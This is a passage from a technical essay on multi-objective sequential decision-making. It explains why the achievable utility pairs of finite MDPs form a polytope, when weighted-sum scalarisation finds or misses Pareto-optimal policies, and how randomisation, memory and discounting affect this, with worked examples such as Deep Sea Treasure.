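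Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken expectation that an agent maximising the combined reward will solve the constrained problem. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a learning algorithm can converge to one even if every policy that solves the constrained problem randomises. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) raises the same objection to methods that search for the best multiplier and then solve the unconstrained problem.

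The 2020 post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, but any strategy other than the equal mixture would let him exploit her by changing his strategy. Similarly, among the policies that tie, only the solution of the constrained problem would still be best if somebody could reset the multiplier afterwards.

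If the principals know which pair they want, the robot can simply mix the ends of the edge. It cuts the cake with probability 3/4 and gives Bob all of it with probability 1/4:

3/4·(20,20) + 1/4·(0,30) = (15,22.5).

Altman gives a linear programme that computes the best mixture of deterministic policies for a constrained problem. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, some optimal policies use randomisation to add no more actions than there are constraints. With one floor, the agent therefore has to randomise at no more than one point, between two actions.

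A floor of 22.5 for Bob also singles out the pair, since every other pair on the frontier either gives him less or is worse for Alice. Learning algorithms often enforce a floor by adjusting the multiplier as they go. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* starts every multiplier at zero and, after each episode, moves it in proportion to the violation, without letting it fall below zero. Applied to the cake, this rule soon brings the multiplier close to 2. When the multiplier is just below 2, the robot cuts the cake, Bob gets 2.5 less than his floor, and the multiplier rises. When it is just above 2, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, he gets 7.5 more than his floor, and the multiplier falls three times as far. The rises and falls balance when the robot cuts the cake three times as often as it gives Bob all of it. The average over many rounds is therefore (15,22.5), although the policy used in any single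 round does not yield this pair.

Moskovitz and colleagues observed such swings in a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, so its final policy depended on when training stopped. Averaging the neural networks' parameters does not solve the problem. Their method instead updates both the policy and the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that the policy itself then converges in the setting they analyse, and that changing only one of the two updates is not enough in general.

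Critch suggests a third remedy, a small change to the players' utility functions that makes the frontier curved, so that each point has its own weights. He leaves the form of the change open. In the cake problem, the change cannot depend only on who gets the cake, because that would move the corners of the triangle but leave its edges straight. It could depend on the random number that the robot draws at the start. Let r be uniform between 0 and 1, and let a whole cake be worth 30 − 0.4r to Bob. If w1/w2 is 0.495, the robot gives Bob the whole cake exactly when r is below 1/4, and cuts the cake otherwise. Alice's expected utility is then 15, and Bob's is 22.5, measured by his original utility function.

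This remedy requires the weights to be set precisely. As w1/w2 rises from 0.48 to 0.5, the robot's policy moves along the whole edge from (0,30) to (20,20), and a smaller adjustment would make that range of ratios even narrower.

The principals can also leave the utilities unchanged and have the agent maximise a curved function of the two expected utilities, such as Nash's product. This function has only one maximum on the edge, and the agent needs no weights to find it. But the agent can no longer treat its task as an ordinary MDP. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a goal that is a curved function of how often the agent visits each state and action cannot, in general, be written as a single reward function that doesn't change over time.

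## Why the policies of a sequential problem form a polytope

An agent that acts over many steps has far more policies than a robot that hands out one cake, but in the standard finite models of sequential choice its achievable set is a polygon whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum with both weights positive. This holds even if the process never ends and the agent, which can change its behaviour at any step, has infinitely many deterministic policies. In other problems with infinitely many options, the frontier can curve, and positive weights can then miss the efficient policies at its ends.

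### Stay or go

An example MDP has two states. In state 1 the agent can "stay", which gives principal 1 a reward of 1 and principal 2 nothing, or "go", which gives neither a reward but leads to state 2. In state 2 the agent has no choices, and principal 2 gets a reward of 2 at every step forever. Both principals *discount* later rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step, so a reward t steps from now counts 0.5^t times as much as an immediate one.

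If the agent stays forever, principal 1 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the pair is (2,0). If it goes at once, principal 2 gets 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2, and the pair is (0,2). A *stationary* policy is one whose choice depends only on the current state, and these are the only two deterministic stationary policies.

Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step in state 1 to decide whether to stay, and call the resulting pair (v1,v2). With probability 1/2 the agent stays, principal 1 gets 1, and the agent faces the same situation one step later, when payoffs count half as much. So v1 = 1/2·(1 + v1/2), which gives v1 = 2/3. Principal 2 gets a total of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 in state 2, counted from the step the agent arrives, so v2 = 1/2·(v2/2) + 1/2·(4/2), which gives v2 = 4/3.

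The pair (2/3,4/3) equals 1/3·(2,0) + 2/3·(0,2). A mixture that chooses once, at the start, between "stay for ever" with probability 1/3 and "go at once" with probability 2/3 therefore achieves the same pair. These probabilities are unequal even though the coin is fair, because an agent that stays has to toss again, whereas going is final.

### Occupancy measures

To see why such a match always exists, we can count visits. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

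x(s,a) = P(s,a at step 0) + γ·P(s,a at step 1) + γ²·P(s,a at step 2) + …

Here γ is the discount factor and P(s,a at step t) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and chooses action a. State 2 has only one action, so x(2) omits the action.

| Policy | x(1,stay) | x(1,go) | x(2) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2,0) |
| Go at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0,2) |
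| Stay with probability 1/2 at each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | (2/3,4/3) |
| Stay with probability 2/3 at each step | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1,1) |

If action a in state s gives principal i the reward ri(s,a), that principal's expected utility is the sum of ri(s,a)·x(s,a) over all states and actions, which is linear in the occupancy measure x. In the example, the pair of expected utilities is (x(1,stay), 2·x(2)). Expected utility is not linear in the probabilities of the agent's choices. For instance, an agent that stays with probability q at each step gives principal 1 an expected utility of 2q/(2 − q).

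Occupancy measures also satisfy an accounting rule. The agent is in state s either because it started there or because it has just arrived, and it arrives one step after it chose the action that led there. For every state s, therefore,

sum over a of x(s,a) = α(s) + γ · sum over s′ and a′ of p(s | s′,a′)·x(s′,a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and p(s | s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. These equations are the *flow constraints*. They hold for every policy, even one that randomises and remembers the past, because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

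The example has two flow constraints:

x(1,stay) + x(1,go) = 1 + 1/2·x(1,stay)

x(2) = 1/2·x(1,go) + 1/2·x(2)

The second equation gives x(2) = x(1,go). Doubling the first equation and rearranging gives x(1,stay) + 2·x(1,go) = 2, so the two expected utilities add up to 2 under every policy. The achievable set is the segment from (2,0) to (0,2), a polygon with no width.

Conversely, any nonnegative numbers x(s,a) that satisfy the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In each state s, let the agent choose action a with probability

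x(s,a) / (sum over a′ of x(s,a′)),

and let it choose anything in states where the sum is zero. The given numbers and this policy's true occupancy measure both satisfy the flow constraints, and both split the visits to each state among the actions in the same proportions. If they differed, their difference would satisfy the constraints without the starting term. The sum of its absolute values would then be at most γ times itself, which is impossible unless the difference is zero.

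For the fair coin, the formula gives (2/3)/(4/3) = 1/2, as it should. For a fair draw between the two deterministic policies, we average the first two rows of the table and get (1, 1/2, 1/2). By the formula, an agent that tosses a coin at every step must then stay with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3 to achieve (1,1).

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and memory adds no achievable pairs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states this for much larger state spaces and credits the proof to Borkar (1988). With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures are the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Each measure's entries are nonnegative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the set of occupancy measures is bounded and is therefore a polytope.

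### From inventories to several objectives

Around 1960, several researchers used these constraints to find the best policy for a single objective. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), Manne wrote a sequential problem as a linear programme whose unknowns are the joint probabilities of each state and decision. The published article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrates the method with inventory control. Manne found the close relationship between dynamic and linear programming interesting whether or not it saved computation.

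Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits d'Epenoux (1960) with the linear programme for discounted rewards, and De Ghellinck and Manne, also in 1960, with the one for average rewards. Cyrus Derman's 1970 book contains the geometric result for averages: the long-run frequencies that all policies can produce form the closed convex hull of those that deterministic stationary policies produce. Derman also added constraints on further costs, so the agent already has to track several totals at once.

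White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) extends dynamic programming to find efficient policies for several discounted rewards. According to Mifrani and Noll, Novák showed in 1989 that linear programming with several objectives also works when the horizon is infinite. Mifrani and Noll's *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) gives the finite-horizon version.

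### Deterministic policies at the corners

A vertex of a polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points in it. The occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy is always a vertex. If it were a weighted average of two others, those two would have to be zero wherever it is zero, since occupancy measures are never negative. Both would then belong to policies that take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancy measures would be the same.

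Conversely, every vertex of the polytope is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. For every vertex of a polytope, some linear function is maximised only there. A linear function of the occupancy measure is the expected total of some reward, and every reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. That policy's occupancy measure maximises the function, so it must be the vertex.

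Every occupancy measure is a weighted average of these vertices. Expected utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so every achievable pair is the same weighted average of the pairs that the deterministic stationary policies yield. There are finitely many such policies, so the achievable set is a polygon (or a segment or a single point). Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, state this for any number of rewards, assuming that the process can start in every state. The argument above does not need that assumption, because what an agent would do in a state it never visits does not affect its occupancy measure.

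Every corner of the polygon comes from a deterministic stationary policy, but many of these policies yield pairs inside the polygon or in the middle of an edge. In a construction from *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026), m choices of 0 or 1 lead to 2^m different expected totals, because each set of states in which the agent chooses 1 gives a different binary sum. If those totals are one principal's expected utility and the other principal always gets nothing, the achievable set is a segment, and only the policies with the lowest and highest totals are at its ends.

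With two principals, every efficient pair of expected utilities lies at a corner or on an edge, so mixing at most two deterministic policies is enough to achieve it. Li and colleagues also work out which deterministic policies can be neighbours on the frontier, and use this in an algorithm that computes the frontier.

### Problems with a last step

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, discounting is unnecessary, but the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Mifrani and Noll therefore count visits separately for each step. The probabilities at the first step must match the starting probabilities, and those at each later step must match the arrivals from the step before. The solutions again form a polytope, but its vertices correspond to deterministic policies whose rule may change from step to step.

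For example, suppose "go" works only half the time, rewards are not discounted, and the agent acts twice. If the agent tries to go at the first step and stays at the second if it is still in state 1, it achieves (1/2,1). If it tries to go both times, it achieves only (0,1), because an agent that arrives in state 2 after the last step earns nothing there. Staying both times yields (2,0), and staying first and then trying to go yields (1,0). The frontier runs from (2,0) to (1/2,1), and the policy that achieves (1/2,1) is not stationary.

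Two policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same visit probabilities. Mifrani and Noll therefore require every policy to choose action 1 in states it never reaches, so that each point of the polytope corresponds to exactly one policy. They use a 1973 theorem by Evans and Steuer to show that positive weights select exactly the efficient policies, as on any polytope.

### Hidden states and full memory

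In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only signals of the state, so the best action may depend on everything it has observed and done so far. If utility depends on the whole sequence of world states, as in Critch and Russell's work, visit counts no longer determine it, because the same visits in another order can have a different utility. But if the process has a last step and the agent remembers everything, a more direct argument shows that the policies form a polytope.

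Suppose the agent makes one of two observations before each of three actions, and chooses each action from two options. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 such sequences, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic policies. The number grows very quickly with the horizon, but it is always finite. Each policy gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each principal. If the agent chooses a policy at random before it starts, the resulting pair is a weighted average of the pairs for the deterministic policies. The set of all such averages is a polygon.

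It remains to show that an agent that randomises at each step cannot achieve anything else. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for players in a game who never forget what they have seen and done, randomising step by step is equivalent to drawing a complete deterministic strategy at the start. His proof also applies to a single agent.

First, an agent whose policy randomises at each step can instead draw all its actions before the process starts. For every possible history, it independently draws one action using the policy's probabilities for that history. The resulting list of actions is a deterministic policy. Each history occurs at most once, so drawing the actions in advance doesn't change any probabilities.

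For the other direction, suppose the agent draws one of its deterministic policies at the start. For each history h, let q(h) be the total probability of the deterministic policies that take the actions in h when they receive the observations in h. An agent that randomises step by step can choose action a after h with probability

q(h followed by a) / q(h).

Along a complete history, the agent's choices contribute the product of these fractions to the history's probability. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, since a new observation does not change which deterministic policies fit the actions so far. The product therefore equals q of the complete history, which is also the factor that the single draw contributes. The probability of the states and observations given the actions is the environment's factor, and it is the same in both cases. So each course of events has the same probability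 under both methods, and each principal's expected utility is the same, whatever the utility functions.

For the agent that draws once between "always left" and "always right", each with probability 1/2, Kuhn's formula gives a fair coin toss at the first step. If the agent went left, only "always left" fits that move, so the agent goes left again with probability 1. To follow this rule, the agent must remember its first move.

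The achievable set is still a polygon when the two principals assign different probabilities to states and observations, because Kuhn's argument changes only how the agent randomises.

### One reward for each choice of weights

In a discounted MDP, the agent can find a policy for given weights w1 and w2 without computing the polygon. Each principal's expected utility is an expected sum of discounted rewards. We can multiply these rewards by the weights and collect the terms that belong to the same step:

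w1·EU1 + w2·EU2 = expected discounted sum of (w1·r1 + w2·r2).

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, derive this for any number of rewards. The weighted problem is an ordinary MDP with the single reward w1·r1 + w2·r2, and *dynamic programming* solves it. This method gives each state a value V(s), the highest weighted total that the agent can expect from there on. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

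V(s) = highest value over a of [w1·r1(s,a) + w2·r2(s,a) + γ · sum over s′ of p(s′ | s,a)·V(s′)].

One can start from any guess of the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. Once the values have converged, choosing an action with the highest value in each state gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

In the example with discount factor 0.5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and starting values of zero give 0.6 for state 1 and 0.8 for state 2 after one pass. The next two passes give 0.9 and 1.2, then 1.05 and 1.4, and the values approach 1.2 and 1.6. Staying for ever is worth 1.2 and going is worth 0.8, which is half of 1.6, so the agent stays. In general, it stays if w1 is larger than w2 and goes if w2 is larger. If the weights are equal, all policies tie, including the one that tosses a coin at every step.

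In a finite-horizon problem with utilities over whole histories, the agent can maximise the single utility function w1·u1 + w2·u2 if both principals have the same beliefs. It works backwards from the last step and, for each history, picks the action with the highest expected weighted utility given what it has observed.

A curved function of the two totals, such as Nash's product, does not fit an ordinary MDP because it cannot be divided among the steps in this way. Suppose the agent collects the rewards (0,3) and then (3,0), without discounting. The product of the totals, (3,3), is 9, but the product of the rewards at each step is 0. Roijers and colleagues use the same two rewards to make this point about a function that measures how far the totals fall short of a target.

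White's extension of dynamic programming does not use weights. Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas (2021), in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, describe it as value iteration, the repeated updating above, with several objectives. Each state gets a set of vectors that do not dominate one another, instead of a single value. They find that the number of solutions is exponential or even infinite in most interesting cases, so they compute with limited precision.

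Mifrani and Noll point out another difficulty with White's equations, which can have solutions that no deterministic policy can achieve using only the current state and the time. Suppose the process starts in A or B with equal probability, both lead to C, and in C the agent chooses between (2,0) and (0,2). The equations allow (2,0) as the continuation from A and (0,2) as the continuation from B, which average to (1,1). But such a policy must make the same choice in C wherever the agent started. To achieve (1,1), the agent has to remember where it started or toss a coin in C.

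### What fails without the conditions

The sets of states and actions must be finite. With a continuum of actions, a single step can already produce a curve, as in the example of the cake that the robot can cut anywhere. Infinitely many states can have the same effect, as with the random number r in Bob's utility of 30 − 0.4r for a whole cake. They can also make coin flips unnecessary, because the agent can let its choice depend on details of the state instead. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are enough, even with several criteria, when no single state ever has positive probability.

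Both principals must also use the same discount factor. Suppose principal 1 still discounts with a factor of 0.5 in the original stay-or-go problem, but principal 2 is more patient and discounts with a factor of 0.8. Arriving in state 2 is now worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 to principal 2, so going at once yields (0,8). Staying for k steps and then going yields

(2 − 2·0.5^k, 8·0.8^k),

that is, (1,6.4), (1.5,5.12), (1.75,4.096) and so on, approaching (2,0), the pair for staying for ever. Along the first edge principal 2 loses 1.6 for each unit that principal 1 gains, and along each further edge the rate is 1.6 times as high as before. All these pairs are therefore corners, and the achievable set is not a polygon. The rates grow without limit, so no positive weights support (2,0), although it is efficient. The same thing happened at the ends of the quarter disc.

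Stationary policies are also no longer enough. If w1/w2 is 2, the best policy is to stay once and then go. After one step, principal 1's future rewards have lost half their value and principal 2's a fifth, so the effective ratio of the weights has dropped from 2 to 1.25. Going is better when this ratio is below 1.6. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or go achieves about (0.67, 6.67). Going at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise staying exactly once is better, yielding about (0.67, 6.93). *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that with different discount factors, a problem with finitely many states and actions may have no stationary policy that is close to optimal.

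Without discounting or a last step, totals can be infinite. An agent that stays forever would give principal 1 an infinite total, and one that goes would do the same for principal 2. Part of the result still holds if the process can end in an absorbing state, where nothing more happens. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, allow policies that postpone the end so long that their occupancy measures are infinite. They prove that every extreme point among the finite measures still comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

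One can also replace the discounted total with the long-run average reward per step. The occupancy measure then gives the share of time the agent spends on each state and action. The flow constraints lose their starting term, γ becomes 1, and the shares must add up to 1. Luo and Pappas (2026) show in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that the shares form a polytope with the deterministic stationary policies at its vertices. They assume that every stationary policy has a single *recurrent class*, a set of states that the agent eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting.

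In their application, a sensor must balance the error of a remote estimate against the number of transmissions. At each corner of the frontier, the sensor transmits once the last successful update reaches a certain age. If 30 per cent of transmissions get through in their simulated robot, the same corner is best whenever the weight on each transmission is between 108.7 and 178.1.

Luo and Pappas also write, not quite correctly, that all policies together achieve exactly the polytope of average costs. An agent could alternate between serving principal 1 and principal 2 for longer and longer periods, so that neither average settles. If we measure each average by the lowest level it keeps returning to, both principals can end up with almost nothing, and this pair of values may lie outside the polytope. But some pair in the polytope is always at least as good for both principals, so the frontier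 stays the same.

The condition of a single recurrent class matters more. The stay-or-go problem violates it, because an agent that always stays in state 1 never reaches state 2, and one that starts in state 2 never leaves. Staying for ever yields an average of (1,0), and going yields (0,2). An agent that goes with any fixed positive probability at each step eventually goes, so its average is also (0,2). Stationary policies therefore achieve only the two ends of the segment between these points. To reach the points in between, the agent must randomise at the first step only and, if it stays then, stay for ever.

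Kallenberg works through a similar problem with three states. The agent starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. From state 1 it can move to state 2 or state 3, from state 3 it can stay or move to state 2, and it cannot leave state 2. It should maximise the average share of time it spends in state 2, up to a limit of 1/2. If the agent never leaves state 3, the largest share it can reach is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. If it leaves state 3 with the same positive probability at every step, the share is 1. The best policy leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, which gives a share of exactly 1/2.

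By Derman's theorem, the frequencies still form a polytope when there are several recurrent classes, but those of a deterministic policy need not be a vertex. In another of Kallenberg's examples, the frequencies of one deterministic policy are the average of those of two others. Kallenberg also cites a 2007 result by Tsitsiklis that checking whether a problem meets the condition is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

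## Where weighted sums miss efficient policies

The achievable set of a finite sequential problem is a polygon only if the agent is allowed to randomise and, when it cannot see the whole state, to use memory. If the agent's designers allow fewer policies, the set can have dents in its boundary, and maximising a weighted sum cannot find the efficient policies inside them.

Suppose a robot has three options, which yield the utility pairs (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10), and it may not randomise. The option (4,4) is Pareto-optimal because neither of the other two dominates it, but no choice of weights selects it. If Alice's weight is w and the other principal's is 1 − w, then (4,4) always scores 4, while the other two score 10w and 10(1 − w), at least one of which is 5 or more.

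If the robot may toss a fair coin to choose between (10,0) and (0,10), it can achieve expected utilities of (5,5), which dominate (4,4). Weighted sums therefore miss an efficient option here only when the robot is not allowed to randomise.

### Refusing to toss a coin

The rule lowers each principal's expected utility by 1 unit, so using it requires a justification. Dislike of risk can't justify it, because each principal's utility function already includes that dislike. For Alice, an even chance of 10 units of utility is exactly as good as 5 for certain.

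There are other reasons not to randomise. Roijers and colleagues see no general case against it, but they think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. A doctor who must account for a decision needs a reason that concerns the patient. In a one-off decision, the loser of the draw has no later round to recover in, and may go back on the agreement. Randomising also makes a machine harder to test, since a dangerous action taken once in ten thousand runs may never appear in a trial.

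Defenders of randomising can answer much of this by proposing that the principals hold a public lottery before they switch the machine on. The machine then follows a deterministic policy, which engineers can test and a court can inspect. The principals can also explain why they held the lottery, since both expected more from it than from (4,4). This answer is weaker if nobody can check that the draw was fair, or if the decision concerns a third party who never agreed to it.

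In a repeated task, an agent that keeps track of the time step can alternate between actions instead of flipping a coin. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White's 1982 paper, with one state and three actions whose rewards are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10,10), while alternating between the other two yields about (15.8,14.2). Alternating dominates always taking the third action whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the agent can also reach any point on the segment between the values of the first two actions by following a suitable fixed schedule of them.

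Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer needs the full set of undominated deterministic policies only when the agent must not randomise, the final choice may follow a nonlinear criterion, and the designer wants a list of policies to choose from later. If the criterion is a weighted sum or the agent may randomise, the policies that maximise weighted sums are enough, together with mixtures of them where needed. If the designer already knows the nonlinear criterion and the agent must not randomise, a single policy is enough, but it may be one that maximises no weighted sum, such as the one that yields (4,4).

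### Ten treasures

*On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) argued that turning several rewards into one has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies, and presented three test problems with known frontiers. The best-known test of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure, which *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 2011 benchmark suite by Vamplew and others. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a small grid and moves one cell at a time. Each step takes 1 unit of time, and the episode ends when it reaches one of ten treasures. The usual version has these distances and values:

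| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

Suppose one principal wants treasure and the other wants the submarine back soon. Among deterministic policies, the shortest route to each treasure is efficient. Going to the farthest treasure instead of the nearest gains 123 units of treasure for 18 more steps, or about 6.8 per step, and no treasure in between offers as good a rate. The weighted sum is therefore highest for the nearest treasure if a step counts for more than about 6.8 units of treasure, and for the farthest if it counts for less, so no choice of weights selects any of the other eight.

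A submarine that may randomise can do better than any of those eight. For example, if it heads for the farthest treasure with probability 73/123 and otherwise takes the nearest, it collects 74 in about 11.7 steps on average, while the direct route to the treasure worth 74 takes 17 steps.

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested weighted sums on this problem in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward will follow each action in each state, and kept a separate estimate for each objective. Their main measure was the *hypervolume*, the area between the pairs an algorithm has found and a poor reference point, here no treasure after 25 steps. The nearest treasure alone covers 1 × 24 = 24, and the farthest adds 123 × 6 = 738. Their total, 762, equals the average that weighted sums achieved over 50 trials. All ten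 treasures would cover 1,155.

The failure comes from the treasure values, not the map. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses a version in which the values rise from 0.7 for the nearest treasure to 23.7 for the farthest, and the gain per extra step shrinks with distance. Weighted sums can in principle find all ten treasures there. But the eighth treasure, worth 20.3, lies exactly on the segment between its neighbours, since the gain is 0.7 per step on both sides. It is therefore never the only maximiser, and a learning algorithm may miss it.

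### Policies without memory

A dent can remain even if the agent may randomise. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions that look the same to its camera. If it has no memory, it must turn left with the same probability p at both. Two left turns lead to Alice, two right turns lead to Bob, and any other route leads to neither. A delivery is worth 10 to the person who gets it, so the robot achieves the pair

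(10p², 10(1 − p)²).

Raising p helps Alice and harms Bob, so every value of p is efficient among the policies without memory. At p = 1/2 the expected utilities are only (2.5, 2.5), because the robot gets lost half the time. The weighted sum 10w·p² + 10(1 − w)·(1 − p)² is U-shaped in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and maximising it never selects the efficient policies in between.

The once-for-all mixture of "always left" and "always right" yields (5,5), but it is not a memoryless policy. At the second junction, the robot has to remember one bit, the result of the draw, because the camera doesn't show it. The robot needs no memory if a designer makes the draw before delivery and installs whichever policy is drawn.

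### One set of parameters

A neural network policy has a similar limit. The network's parameters determine its behaviour, and the agent carries only one set. To mix two policies, the agent would need both sets of parameters, or a network large enough to take the result of the random draw between the policies as an input.

Averaging the parameters does not achieve the same thing. Suppose a car's network has one parameter, the steering angle, and the car can pass an obstacle by steering 10 degrees to the left or right. With the average of the two settings, the car drives straight into the obstacle.

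*Rewarded soup*, which researchers have also applied to language models, trains one network for each reward and interpolates their parameters. Li and colleagues note that the known proof of its optimality assumes rewards that are quadratic in the parameters, which does not hold for MDPs in general. For example, if each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters, θ1 or θ2, then the best parameters for weights w1 and w2 are w1·θ1 + w2·θ2. Such rewards are concave functions of the parameters, so maximising weighted sums with nonnegative weights also reaches every efficient setting.

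*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) pointed out that, for networks that learn several tasks at once, minimising a weighted sum of the tasks' errors cannot reach a concave part of the frontier. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when such parts exist in a simple model. A shared layer reduces each input to q numbers, and each of k tasks has its own output layer that combines them linearly into a prediction. If q is at least k, every task can reach its best linear fit at the same time, and the frontier is a single point. If q is smaller, improving the fit on one task can worsen the fit on another.

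When q = 1, all tasks have to use multiples of the same number. Each task's best linear predictions for the training examples form a vector. The network's weights in effect fix one direction, and each task's predictions are the projection of its vector onto that direction. Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums find the whole frontier if one can reverse the signs of some of these vectors so that no two of them have a negative inner product. They also prove the converse under two assumptions about the frontier's shape, neither of which is needed for three tasks.

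With two tasks, the condition always holds, because reversing one vector turns a negative inner product into a positive one. An agent of this kind that serves only two principals can therefore reach every efficient policy by maximising weighted sums.

The condition can fail with three tasks. Suppose the three vectors have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.2. At least one inner product stays negative whichever vectors' signs we reverse. One network captures 36 per cent of each task's best fit, measured by squared length, and no other network is at least as good on all three. For any two of the tasks, there is also a network that captures 60 per cent of both and nothing of the third. The two tasks with the largest weights have at least two thirds of the total weight, so the network that fits those two has a weighted average of at least 40 per cent. The first network's weighted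 average is always 36 per cent, so it never maximises a weighted sum.

Hu and colleagues show that if the vectors are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially in the square of the number of tasks. There is a similar condition for q = k − 1, but the cases in between remain open.

They tested the prediction on SARCOS, a data set for predicting a robot arm's torques from its position, velocity and acceleration. With q = 1 and three torques that violate the condition, they fitted 100,000 networks with random weights on the tasks. The results clustered near the corners of the frontier and along parts of its edges, leaving a large area in the middle empty. Two versions of an algorithm that looks for steps that improve all tasks together reached balanced points in that area.

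However, each of those algorithms produced only one point, not a frontier. Hu and colleagues do not recommend either in particular, and they acknowledge experiments from 2022 in which well-tuned weighted sums did as well as specialised methods on larger, nonlinear networks. Their theory shows that a dent can exist in a network with as few as two linear layers, but not how deep the dents are in the networks people actually use.

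The proposed remedy is to choose at random among the three lopsided networks. This captures 40 per cent of each task on average and so dominates the balanced network.

### Two ways to apply a nonlinear function

The principals may also reject the weighted sum itself. Suppose they want the robot to maximise the lower of their two utilities. This instruction is ambiguous, because the robot can take expectations before or after it takes the minimum. Cassimon and colleagues use the literature's names for the two criteria: *scalarised expected returns* for a function of the expected totals, and *expected scalarised returns* for the expectation of a function of the totals.

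A fair coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) gives each principal an expected utility of 5, so the lower expected utility is 5. But one principal gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected value of the lower utility is 0. The option (4,4) scores 4 on both criteria. A robot that maximises the lower expected utility therefore tosses the coin, while one that maximises the expected value of the lower utility chooses (4,4).

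Cassimon and colleagues suggest choosing the criterion by how often the policy will run. Traffic lights follow the same policy many times a day, so the average result matters. A search for the best neural network design may run only once, and the user then has only that one result to use.

A strictly increasing function of the expected utilities has its maximum on the frontier, since a dominating pair would score higher. Luo and Pappas add that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies reaches this maximum. The agent can maximise such a nonlinear criterion with a policy that maximises a weighted sum or a mixture of such policies, though the maximum may lie between the endpoints of an edge.

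The expectation of a function, by contrast, assigns a mixture the average of the values of the policies mixed, so randomising never improves on the best of them. For the same reason, maximising it can lead to a policy that both principals like less than an available alternative. Alice and Bob each prefer the coin toss to (4,4), but the robot will not toss the coin. Someone who thinks a machine should never leave one principal with nothing may welcome this, but the resulting policy is not Pareto-optimal in expected utility.

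The agent also needs different kinds of memory under the two criteria. Roijers and colleagues describe a state that the agent can reach after collecting either (5,0) or (3,3), where it chooses between (4,4) and (0,5). Suppose both histories are equally likely and the agent again cares about the lower of the two totals.

| Last choice | Expected totals | Lower expected total | Expected lower total |
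|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4,4) | (8,5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0,5) | (4,6.5) | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin | (6,6) | 6 | 4.75 |
| (0,5) after (5,0), and (4,4) after (3,3) | (6,6) | 6 | 6 |

An agent that randomises with a coin flip does as well as one that remembers what it has collected if the function is applied to the expected totals, but only the agent that remembers reaches 6 if the objective is the expected value of the function.

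### Chebyshev scalarisation

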